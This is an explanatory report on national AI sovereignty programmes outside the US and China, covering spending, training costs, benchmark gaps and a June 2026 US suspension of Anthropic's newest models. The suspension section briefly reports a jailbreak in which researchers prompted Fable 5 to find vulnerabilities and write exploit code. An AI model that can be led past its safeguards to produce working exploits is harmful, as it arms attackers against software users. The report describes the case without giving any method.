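# National AI sovereignty programmes, strategic advantage and AI treaties: the position of countries other than the United States and China

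## Which countries are building their own AI, and why

A sovereign AI programme is a government-backed effort to own or control AI models, computing centres, data or companies inside the country. By the middle of 2026 about one country in three had started one, according to *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that counts these programmes. Most of these governments see sovereignty as compatible with using foreign technology. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible* (2026) defines it as a spectrum of strategies, short of self-sufficiency, that give a country more room to make its own decisions about AI. Programmes on that spectrum are as different as a model that Swiss universities trained, a cloud that Oracle operates in Abu Dhabi and a British fund that buys shares in start-ups.

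Much of the money and most of the debate concern foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time, so a model can lose that status when better ones appear. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine what the model produces), and anyone with the hardware can run it. Customers use a closed model by sending requests to machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls. Governments care about the difference because a foreign company can cut off access to a closed model but cannot easily take back a copy of an open-weight model that is already on someone else's computers. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, does not yet exist,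 but much strategic thinking considers what would happen if one country got it first.

The United States and China are the AI superpowers, and their companies develop the most capable models. A middle power is a country that cannot match them but has enough wealth, industry or diplomatic weight to influence them. The United Kingdom, South Korea, France, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) would qualify.

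### From an essay to a policy

In his June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth predicted that progress in machine learning would push governments to treat AI as a national asset. He expected machine learning to create vast businesses, destroy jobs, change warfare and eventually speed up science. A country that led in any of these areas might pull far ahead of the rest, so he thought governments would feel forced to act. He listed nine things they could do, roughly from the most common to the least. The list starts with funding university research, includes buying stakes in companies and blocking foreign takeovers, and ends with nationalisation. He expected governments to use the more drastic measures much more often.

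Hogarth's main example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. He found it hard to believe that Britain was better off for the sale, and asked whether the government should try to reverse it. His concern was partly economic, and drew on an argument by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. If the profits of AI go to a handful of American and Chinese companies, other countries cannot tax those profits to support workers who lose their jobs, and may become economically dependent on whichever superpower supplies their software.

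Some governments had acted before he published. In January 2018 France announced that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need its approval, and in May South Korea expanded its AI plan to $2.2 billion, aiming to join the global top four by 2022. These early measures were mostly research budgets and takeover rules. Governments rushed to build national models and computing centres after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. CNAS counts one sovereign AI project in January 2023 and 184, in 67 countries, by mid-2026.

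Hogarth reasoned that Germany, Singapore, the UK or Canada could in theory compete directly with the superpowers, because the leading companies' computing costs were small next to a government budget. That premise is now outdated, as it relied on 2018 costs of hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The gap in money and machines

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $720–740 billion, based on what the companies told investors that October. The same four companies spent $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). These totals somewhat overstate spending on AI, since they include other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. Public programmes are still much smaller. Hogarth complained in 2018 that Britain was putting only about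 £500 million into AI over several years, and wondered what would happen if it spent closer to its defence budget of £45 billion. The Sovereign AI Fund that the British government launched in April 2026 has £500 million, an amount the four American companies spent roughly every seven hours in the third quarter of that year.

Private investment is just as lopsided. Investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies worldwide in 2025, and $285.9 billion of it went to the United States, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). China received $12.4 billion and the UK, in third place, $5.9 billion. All countries other than the United States and China, including the UK, shared about $46 billion.

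These figures leave out government money, which is a serious omission for some countries. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese state investment funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The UAE is one of the two biggest public spenders in CNAS's index, yet it is not among the fifteen largest destinations for private investment in 2025. Output is a little less concentrated than capital. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea.

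Estimates of the combined US and Chinese share of the world's AI computing power differ. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* puts it at 90 percent, based on June 2025 data about large computing clusters. A newer estimate in *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, uses customs records to trace chips. It finds that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, leaving 18 percent for all other countries. This estimate is probably more reliable because customs records also cover chips outside the well-known clusters. China's share is the least certain part, because Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of the country's computing power through 2025.

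A country can host AI chips without controlling them. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, wherever the machines were located. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that many large systems are rented out over the internet, so a data centre in one country may serve customers in another. It also found that the UK, Germany and Japan, all traditional supercomputing powers, now play only marginal roles in AI supercomputing.

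### What governments pay for

CNAS's Sovereign AI Index tries to list every government-backed project outside the two superpowers since December 2022. The rules are in a methodology memo, CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which accompanied the first version in April. A project has to pass three tests:

- The government has put its commitment in a document, such as a law, a contract or a grant agreement, and has also contributed something of value. Money counts, and so do land, tax credits and time on public computers.

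- The project has an explicit strategic purpose: national security, the economy, or the country's language and culture.

- It provides computing, a model or a dataset above a minimum size. The floor is $2 million of public money for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data. Where a government keeps the budget to itself, CNAS's researchers judge by the hardware or the size of the model.

To qualify, computing centres must be in the country or its region. A ministry's purchase of an off-the-shelf chatbot does not count. Projects that a government has formally announced are included even if nobody has started building them, though CNAS acknowledges that some may never go ahead.

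On this basis infrastructure accounts for 59 percent of all 184 projects, models for 32 percent and data for 9 percent. Infrastructure's share of new projects rose from 62 percent in the second half of 2025 to 80 percent in the first half of 2026 because governments started fewer projects of other kinds. The total number of new projects fell from 51 to 41. Based on the percentages, new infrastructure projects went from about 32 to about 33, while other new projects fell from about 19 to about 8. That drop covers only half a year and may not last.

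Some of the index's growth also comes from better searching. The first version had 139 projects, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by one of the index's compilers. The second version has 45 more, but only 41 projects date from the first half of 2026, so at least four of the additions are older projects that CNAS had missed or left out.

A larger problem with the percentages is that every project counts once, whatever its size, so a $2 million cluster counts as much as a data centre that costs billions. CNAS finds that the top ten countries by spending account for roughly 90 percent of disclosed investment, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. These figures, too, mix announced money with money already spent. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, and 40 percent of the countries in the index back just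 one project.

More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, usually an American one, and Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that name the existing model they build on, 14 use Meta's open-weight Llama models. About 40 percent of all model projects now train a model from scratch, though CNAS judges all of the resulting models to be far behind the frontier.

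### Five programmes

Lawfare lists Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the UAE among the governments that directly support national models. The five programmes below illustrate how much the designs vary.

- The United Kingdom's Sovereign AI Fund typically invests £1–10 million in a British AI company, and can add up to a million hours of chip time on public supercomputers. By July 2026 it had bought into four companies, including one that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis started and another from David Silver, who used to lead its work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

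- South Korea's science ministry funds foundation models that Korean companies train from scratch, as part of a plan to become one of the top three AI powers. A consortium under SK Telecom trained one of them, A.X K1, in about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips, and published the weights for anyone to use, as CNAS records.

- India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country, and CNAS credits it with four new infrastructure programmes in the first half of 2026. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that February it presented two models from earlier projects, Sarvam and Param2.

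- Abu Dhabi, in the UAE, has a sovereign AI cloud with a budget of $3.54 billion, which Oracle operates on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. The government wants to use AI throughout its own departments without letting sensitive data leave the emirate.

- Switzerland trained an open-weight model called Apertus from scratch at its public universities. The canton of Ticino then adapted it to translate confidential documents, a task at which CNAS reports that it beats one of Meta's Llama models.

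### The reasons governments give

Security is usually the main reason countries build their own AI. Ministries, armies and intelligence services want to use AI on material they are unwilling to send abroad, partly because foreign suppliers are subject to the laws of their home countries. The American CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets the authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data, even if it is stored in other countries. Chatham House reports growing unease about this even among American allies, and thinks it is pushing middle powers towards domestic computing and open models. Some programmes are openly military, such as France's defence AI programme and the defence data platform that Ukraine is building.

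A second worry is losing access to foreign models. A hospital system or tax office that runs on a foreign model depends on the supplier, and on the supplier's government, to keep the service going. CNAS attributes the rise in models trained from scratch to this fear. The loss of access to American models in June 2026 was a concrete example.

Building AI to serve a local language and culture is a more modest project. A government that wants a chatbot to handle Catalan or Korean properly, or to know the country's history and institutions, can often train an existing open-weight model further on local text. Catalonia launched a regional language model in 2023, and Chile leads work on Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America.

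The industrial case is partly the usual one about jobs, investment and productivity. A narrower version is to back AI for a sector where the country already has valuable data or a strong position. South Korea is paying for a shipbuilding model and Taiwan for a finance model, while Turkey supports models for health and finance. Lee's argument about tax is also part of the industrial case, since a country can tax the profits of a domestic company much more easily than those of one in California.

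The last reason is bargaining power. CNAS does not list it separately, although the wish for autonomy from the superpowers comes close. Hogarth said a stronger AI industry would give Britain "a credible seat at the table" when countries settle global questions about AI. He also argued that the stronger the smaller countries became in the short term, the more likely AI was to eventually become a global public good, under an organisation that served all countries. He saw national programmes as a step towards international control, and suggested something like the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority.

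The Soviet Union would not accept the Baruch Plan, and states eventually agreed to a much looser arrangement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the UK, France and China. They promise not to pass on their weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members, more than 180 of them, promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, compare a country's declared stocks of nuclear material with what they find on site. The agency's board can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone itself.

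## What a national model costs and how good it is

A government can get its own foundation model by training one from scratch, training somebody else's open-weight model further, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one (distillation). The chip time costs between a few thousand dollars and tens of millions, and each method leaves the country dependent on foreigners for something different.

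### Training from scratch, further training and distillation

Training from scratch begins with random parameters. The developer feeds in trillions of tokens of text (words or pieces of words), and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. This takes thousands of AI chips running for weeks or months, and engineers who can keep them working together. Afterwards the developer trains the model on examples of good answers, and often by reinforcement learning, so that it follows instructions and solves problems.

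The country then has a model that no foreign company can relicense or discontinue, though most of the tools still come from abroad. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) documents this dependence unusually well for the Swiss model. The Swiss engineers trained it on Nvidia chips, with software they built on Nvidia's training code, and took the multilingual text from a public collection of web pages. They found a workaround when the machines handled memory badly, but a full repair needed a new version of the driver software.

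The start-up Sarvam AI trained India's largest language models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B. Its founder claimed "no data dependency", according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026), but the company's technical account, *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, mentions prompts from open datasets. Nvidia also gave technical support, according to Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B And 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0*.

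Downloading an open-weight model and training it further on local text or specialist documents is much cheaper than training from scratch, because somebody else has already paid for the general abilities. Sarvam AI built its earlier Sarvam M this way, using Mistral Small from the privately owned French company Mistral, before it trained a model from scratch. Developers who take this route depend on the original company mainly for the next version. Many national models build on Meta's Llama, but Epoch AI lists Meta's newer Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through the company's own service. Meta said around then that it would "eventually" offer open versions of its new models. Governments can keep using the Llama copies they have, but those copies will fall further behind.

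In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model (the student) on answers that a stronger model (the teacher) has written to a large number of questions. Strictly, the term means training the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the looser use inaccurate, but it is now the common one.

The best-documented case of distillation is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, whose answers DeepSeek used to train several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the teacher scored 71.5 percent. The student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, the one with 7 billion scored 49.1 percent, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 33.8 percent. About 4 billion tokens of the teacher's output can be enough for distillation. Training the 32-billion-parameter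 student on that much text once takes around 530 hours on a single high-end chip, plus the computing needed to generate the text. The students were already capable models, so distillation added to training from scratch but did not replace it.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models may do better on the tests they were optimised for than on other work. Developers still need to do their own reinforcement learning to get reliable reasoning in many settings, and frontier companies can limit distillation by reserving their best models for selected customers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers. How much this helped them is disputed. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight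 model released up to that time, and distillation from American models probably contributed relatively little to it.

A country that distils a closed model needs the model's owner to cooperate, or at least fail to notice, each time it updates its own model. It can avoid this by distilling an open-weight model, which it can run on its own machines, but the result will probably be no better overall than the open-weight model that everyone else can download.

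### What a training run costs

Developers can estimate training compute, which is also the quantity that some proposed treaties would limit, with a simple rule:

Training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters, for a total of about six. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, so the rule counts only the parameters that process a given token, called active parameters. Epoch AI uses the same factor of six to estimate the compute used to train a DeepSeek model.

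Under the rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the size of the larger Apertus model, takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer uses H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and each manages an effective 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the run takes about 4.4 million chip-hours, or 45 days on 4,096 chips. Rental prices vary by provider and contract. At an assumed $2 to $4 per chip-hour, the run costs about $9–18 million.

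Actual runs cost more than the rule suggests. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that Apertus took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about 7 percent more than the rule gives, probably because the rule leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another. The main run used around 6 million chip-hours, excluding failures and downtime. They think a repeat would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips. That is 8.8 million chip-hours, twice the figure from the rule, and would cost $18–35 million at the same assumed rents.

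Even this leaves out most of what a developer spends. According to Epoch AI, AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and even two Chinese developers with small budgets, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Salaries are another large expense. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. The Apertus report lists about a hundred people, 17 of them in the core team, though many were academics whose universities would have paid them anyway. A government also has to pay for reinforcement learning and for the machines that will answer users' questions.

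The Indian government's support for Sarvam AI is at least ten times the estimated chip cost of the main training runs for Sarvam 30B and 105B. The financial and computing support comes to ₹246.72 crore, somewhat under $30 million, according to PIB, the government's press office. By the rule, the two runs together needed about 660,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.3–2.6 million at the assumed rents. Some of the support pays for speech models, and mixture-of-experts models tend to use chips less efficiently than the calculation assumes, but neither is likely to explain the whole difference.

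Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, about 10 and 80 times as much as the example run, though it marks both numbers as speculative. At the same chip speed and rents, these runs would cost roughly $90–180 million and $0.7–1.4 billion. Both models date from the summer of 2025, and Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for newer ones such as GPT-5.5.

Leading open-weight models are much closer to Apertus in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 used 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 × 10^24, both slightly below Apertus. A middle power can clearly afford a training run of that size. Matching the models' quality is harder because it also depends on experiments, data and post-training.

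### Four national models

The table applies the rule to the two Swiss and two Indian models. The token counts come from the developers. The parameter counts for Sarvam 105B come from *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Calculated compute (FLOP) | Public support | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
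| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Time on the public supercomputer Alps | September 2025 |
| Apertus 8B (Switzerland) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | Time on Alps | September 2025 |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | 106 billion, about 10 billion active | 12 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | Share of ₹246.72 crore | March 2026 |
| Sarvam 30B (India) | 30 billion, 2.4 billion active | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10^23 | Share of ₹246.72 crore | March 2026 |

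The training compute for South Korea's A.X K1 was probably between the two largest figures. Its 73-day run used at most 2.7 million chip-hours, or about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at the speed assumed for the H100.

Apertus 8B and Sarvam 105B were trained with the same amount of compute, but on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, Apertus 8B scores 60.9 and Sarvam 105B scores 90.6. Each developer tested its own model in its own way, so the exact difference means little. Still, the Indian model is newer, has far more parameters and had extensive reinforcement learning, which the Swiss team had not yet tried. A country that only matches the compute of another developer's training run can easily end up with a much weaker model.

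### Scores against free models

Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran the same tests on Apertus, several other publicly supported models, and a number of free models from American and Chinese companies. They had an interest in Apertus doing well, so its poor results are more convincing.

| Model | Origin | Exam questions (MMLU) | Coding and mathematics | Cultural knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 69.6 | 54.4 | 61.5 |
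| EuroLLM 22B | Several European countries | 65.3 | 53.0 | 57.0 |
| Apertus 8B | Switzerland | 60.9 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| ALLaM 7B | Saudi Arabia | 62.9 | 38.5 | 55.2 |
| Salamandra 7B | Spain | 52.4 | 19.4 | 52.8 |
| Teuken 7B | Germany | 49.0 | 27.7 | 49.7 |
| Minerva 7B | Italy | 30.7 | 14.5 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | 87.5 | 74.3 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | China | 86.6 | 74.6 | 66.8 |
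| Llama 3.1 8B | United States | 72.4 | 60.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | China | 79.1 | 68.8 | 60.4 |

On exam questions, coding and mathematics, every national model scores lower than the free models of similar size. Qwen3 8B outscores Apertus 70B on coding and mathematics with about a ninth of the parameters. The gap is smaller on cultural knowledge, where Apertus 8B does slightly better than Llama 3.1 8B. But on a set of questions about Switzerland itself, Apertus 70B scored 67.2, behind Llama 3.3 (74.3), Qwen2.5 (70.0) and Google's much smaller Gemma 3 27B (71.0).

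Part of the explanation is that the Swiss team accepted restrictions that most developers do not. It used only openly available data and removed the pages of any site that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including from older copies of the web. It also changed the training method so that the model would not reproduce texts word for word. These choices may well be worth some lost points, but the team could have built a Swiss model without them.

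Sarvam AI's own results look better. In its tests, Sarvam 105B does about as well as gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It is slightly ahead on MMLU (90.6 to 90.0), slightly behind on hard science questions (78.7 to 80.1) and further behind on fixing real software bugs (45.0 to 50.6). Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost seven times the calculated figure for Sarvam 105B. That would be an impressive result for a first large model, but the company's figures need some caution because its post gives two different scores for Sarvam 30B on the same mathematics contest, 80.0 in the table and 88.3 in the text.

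The same tests include Mistral Small 3.2, a useful private-sector comparison. Sarvam 30B scores slightly higher on MMLU (85.1 to 80.5) and much higher in mathematics (97.0 to 69.4). The mathematics gap is mostly because Sarvam 30B works through a problem at length before it answers and Mistral Small 3.2 does not.

Sarvam's models look weaker on independent tests. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Sarvam 105B scored 18 in April 2026, Sarvam 30B scored 12 and the older Sarvam M scored 8. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), using figures from the index's website, reports June 2026 scores of 51 for Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The index may have changed in between, so the comparison is rough, but a revision is unlikely to explain most of the 33-point gap between Sarvam 105B and GLM-5.2. The US government's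 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but still behind the leading American models.

### Gains in local languages

The case for national models is stronger in languages that large companies neglect. Romansh, one of Switzerland's four official languages, is the clearest example. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested translation between German and six written forms of Romansh, and Apertus 70B beat Llama 3.3 in all six. They used BLEU, which rates how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. Apertus scored 44.7 and Llama 35.6 when translating from the standard written form into German. Translating into Romansh was harder for both models, with Apertus scoring 15.2 and Llama 11.9 in the Sursilvan variety.

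To test its Sarvam 105B model in Indian languages, Sarvam AI wrote 110 prompts in English and had them translated into 22 languages, each in both its native script and the Latin letters many Indians use in messages. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers and chose Sarvam 105B's about 90 percent of the time on average, and 84 percent in science, mathematics and coding. The margin is large, but the company designed the test and relied on one AI model as the judge. Independent testing with native speakers would be more persuasive.

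A national model can also cost less to run. Before a model can process text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, and a tokenizer designed mainly for English splits words in Indian languages into many tokens. Each token adds to the user's bill and waiting time. Sarvam AI reports that its tokenizer needs fewer tokens per word than other open-source tokenizers, particularly for smaller languages such as Odia and Santali.

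In Korean, the measured advantage over free models is narrow on at least one important task. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests by the Korean company Upstage, in which its model scored 86.8 points for producing office documents, 1.8 more than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Upstage found the widest margins in honesty, safety and the treatment of contested Korean issues. It argues that a foreign model's answers can be in fluent Korean and still reflect foreign assumptions about what is harmful or controversial. That seems plausible, although Upstage had to decide what the proper Korean answers were.

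For a government choosing what to fund, the right comparison is between a model trained from scratch and a free model further trained on the same local text. None of these comparisons quite does that, and the Swiss team compared Apertus with a Llama that had no such further training. A small piece of evidence from Norwegian favours further training, the cheaper method. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) first considered Viking, a Finnish family of models with up to 33 billion parameters, for its Norwegian tests. It instead used AI Sweden's Nordic-Llama3-8B, a version of Meta's Llama, because it did better in Norwegian at about a quarter of the size. This is only one case, and Viking may have been a weak model.

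In India, by contrast, both models that Sarvam AI trained from scratch scored higher than the one it built on Mistral Small, but they were also newer. A fair test would use the best free model available when the national model comes out.

### How far behind the free models are

The best open-weight models are less than a year behind the frontier by all estimates, so a government may not need its own model to get a good one. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate, from October 2025, was about three months.

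These figures measure how long ago a closed model first reached the level of today's best open-weight model. They do not measure how long an open-weight developer will take to reach today's frontier, which depends on how fast both sides improve.

In cyber security, the lag seems longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. The longest simulated attack AISI describes has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

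The lag had shortened from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and warns that its findings do not apply to other abilities. The results also do not show whether open-weight developers will soon match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of 6 to 7 months for the cyber lag, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

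Other measurements fall in the same range. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind across several fields, according to the news site Signal and Syntax (2026). The lag changes with each release. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI on important benchmarks.

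Free models still cost money to run, but often much less than closed ones. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The difference was much larger between Opus 4.5 ($12.50) and DeepSeek V4-Pro ($0.28). Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks.

### Whether a national model beats the free alternative

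For general use, a national model is usually a worse choice than a free open-weight one. The best open-weight models are a few months behind the frontier, and the national models with published independent scores are far behind those. A tax office that wants help summarising documents or writing software would almost certainly do better running a free open-weight model on its own computers, which also keeps the data in the country and prevents unannounced changes. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), which compares Gemini with the Korean open-weight model K-EXAONE, notes that researchers can keep and rerun an open-weight model indefinitely, while a company may alter a hosted one.

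The exceptions are fairly specific. Apertus is better at Romansh than the free model its developers compared it with, and was probably trained on cleaner data than nearly any other model of its size. Its developers also published the training data, the code and the intermediate versions, so outside auditors can examine how the model was made. Most open-weight developers reveal little about their data. A court or a health service might reasonably care more about this openness than about a few points on a coding test.

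If a government only wants a model that handles its language well, it would be sensible to start by further training an existing model, because that is far cheaper. By the compute rule, training a 70-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens of local text takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 29,000 chip-hours. At the rents assumed earlier, that costs around $60,000–120,000, less than one percent of the $9–18 million for training the same model from scratch. Collecting 100 billion good tokens would be harder, and for a language as small as Romansh it is probably impossible.

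## How a country can lose access to foreign AI

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, to stop all foreigners from using its two newest models. By that night nobody, including Americans, could use them. The interruption lasted 18 days and is the clearest example so far of how quickly a country can lose access to a foreign model.

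### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to selected organisations because the models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), it extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries around the start of June. On 9 June it released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, went on general sale.

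Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing an export control, a rule that requires a government licence to transfer a good, technology or service to foreigners. Axios' *Scoop* reports that Anthropic needed a licence for the export, re-export or domestic transfer of either model, and faced financial and civil penalties if it did not comply. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

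Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking logins would not have been enough because, as Greenberg Traurig points out, many companies build a model into their own software, which sends requests to the model on behalf of employees of any nationality. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

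The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. The administration had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to delay the release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the other company was Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

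In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a commercial product, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

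Evidence published since then mostly supports Anthropic on the technical point. In the company's tests, several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, also found no risk beyond those already posed by other public models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). If Anthropic and Stamos are right, the order did not deprive attackers abroad of anything they needed.

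American organisations regained access first. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of them. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but when Anthropic announced this, it was still negotiating over Mythos 5 for its international partners. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had added a safeguard against the Amazon technique and promised the government expanded early access to future models.

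### How allied governments reacted

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, treated the suspension as a problem of concentration and did not accuse Washington of bad faith. "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," he said in Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), but he thought countries would be at fault if they accepted the situation and failed to diversify. Carney, a former central banker, also compared the situation to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

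The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the case a further illustration of why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, said Europe must not remain an open market that depends on technology controlled elsewhere. In Britain, the MP Al Carns, who had resigned as armed forces minister that week, said British hospitals had been piloting the model and British companies had been testing it. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*, a Romanian summary of reactions, reports Haddad's and Carns's remarks.

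Some European researchers responded by calling for joint European investment in models, but Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete and should instead secure access through contracts and credible trade threats.

### Restrictions without an order

Two weeks after the Anthropic letter, the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first, and OpenAI agreed. The request came from the two White House offices responsible for cyber security and science policy. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

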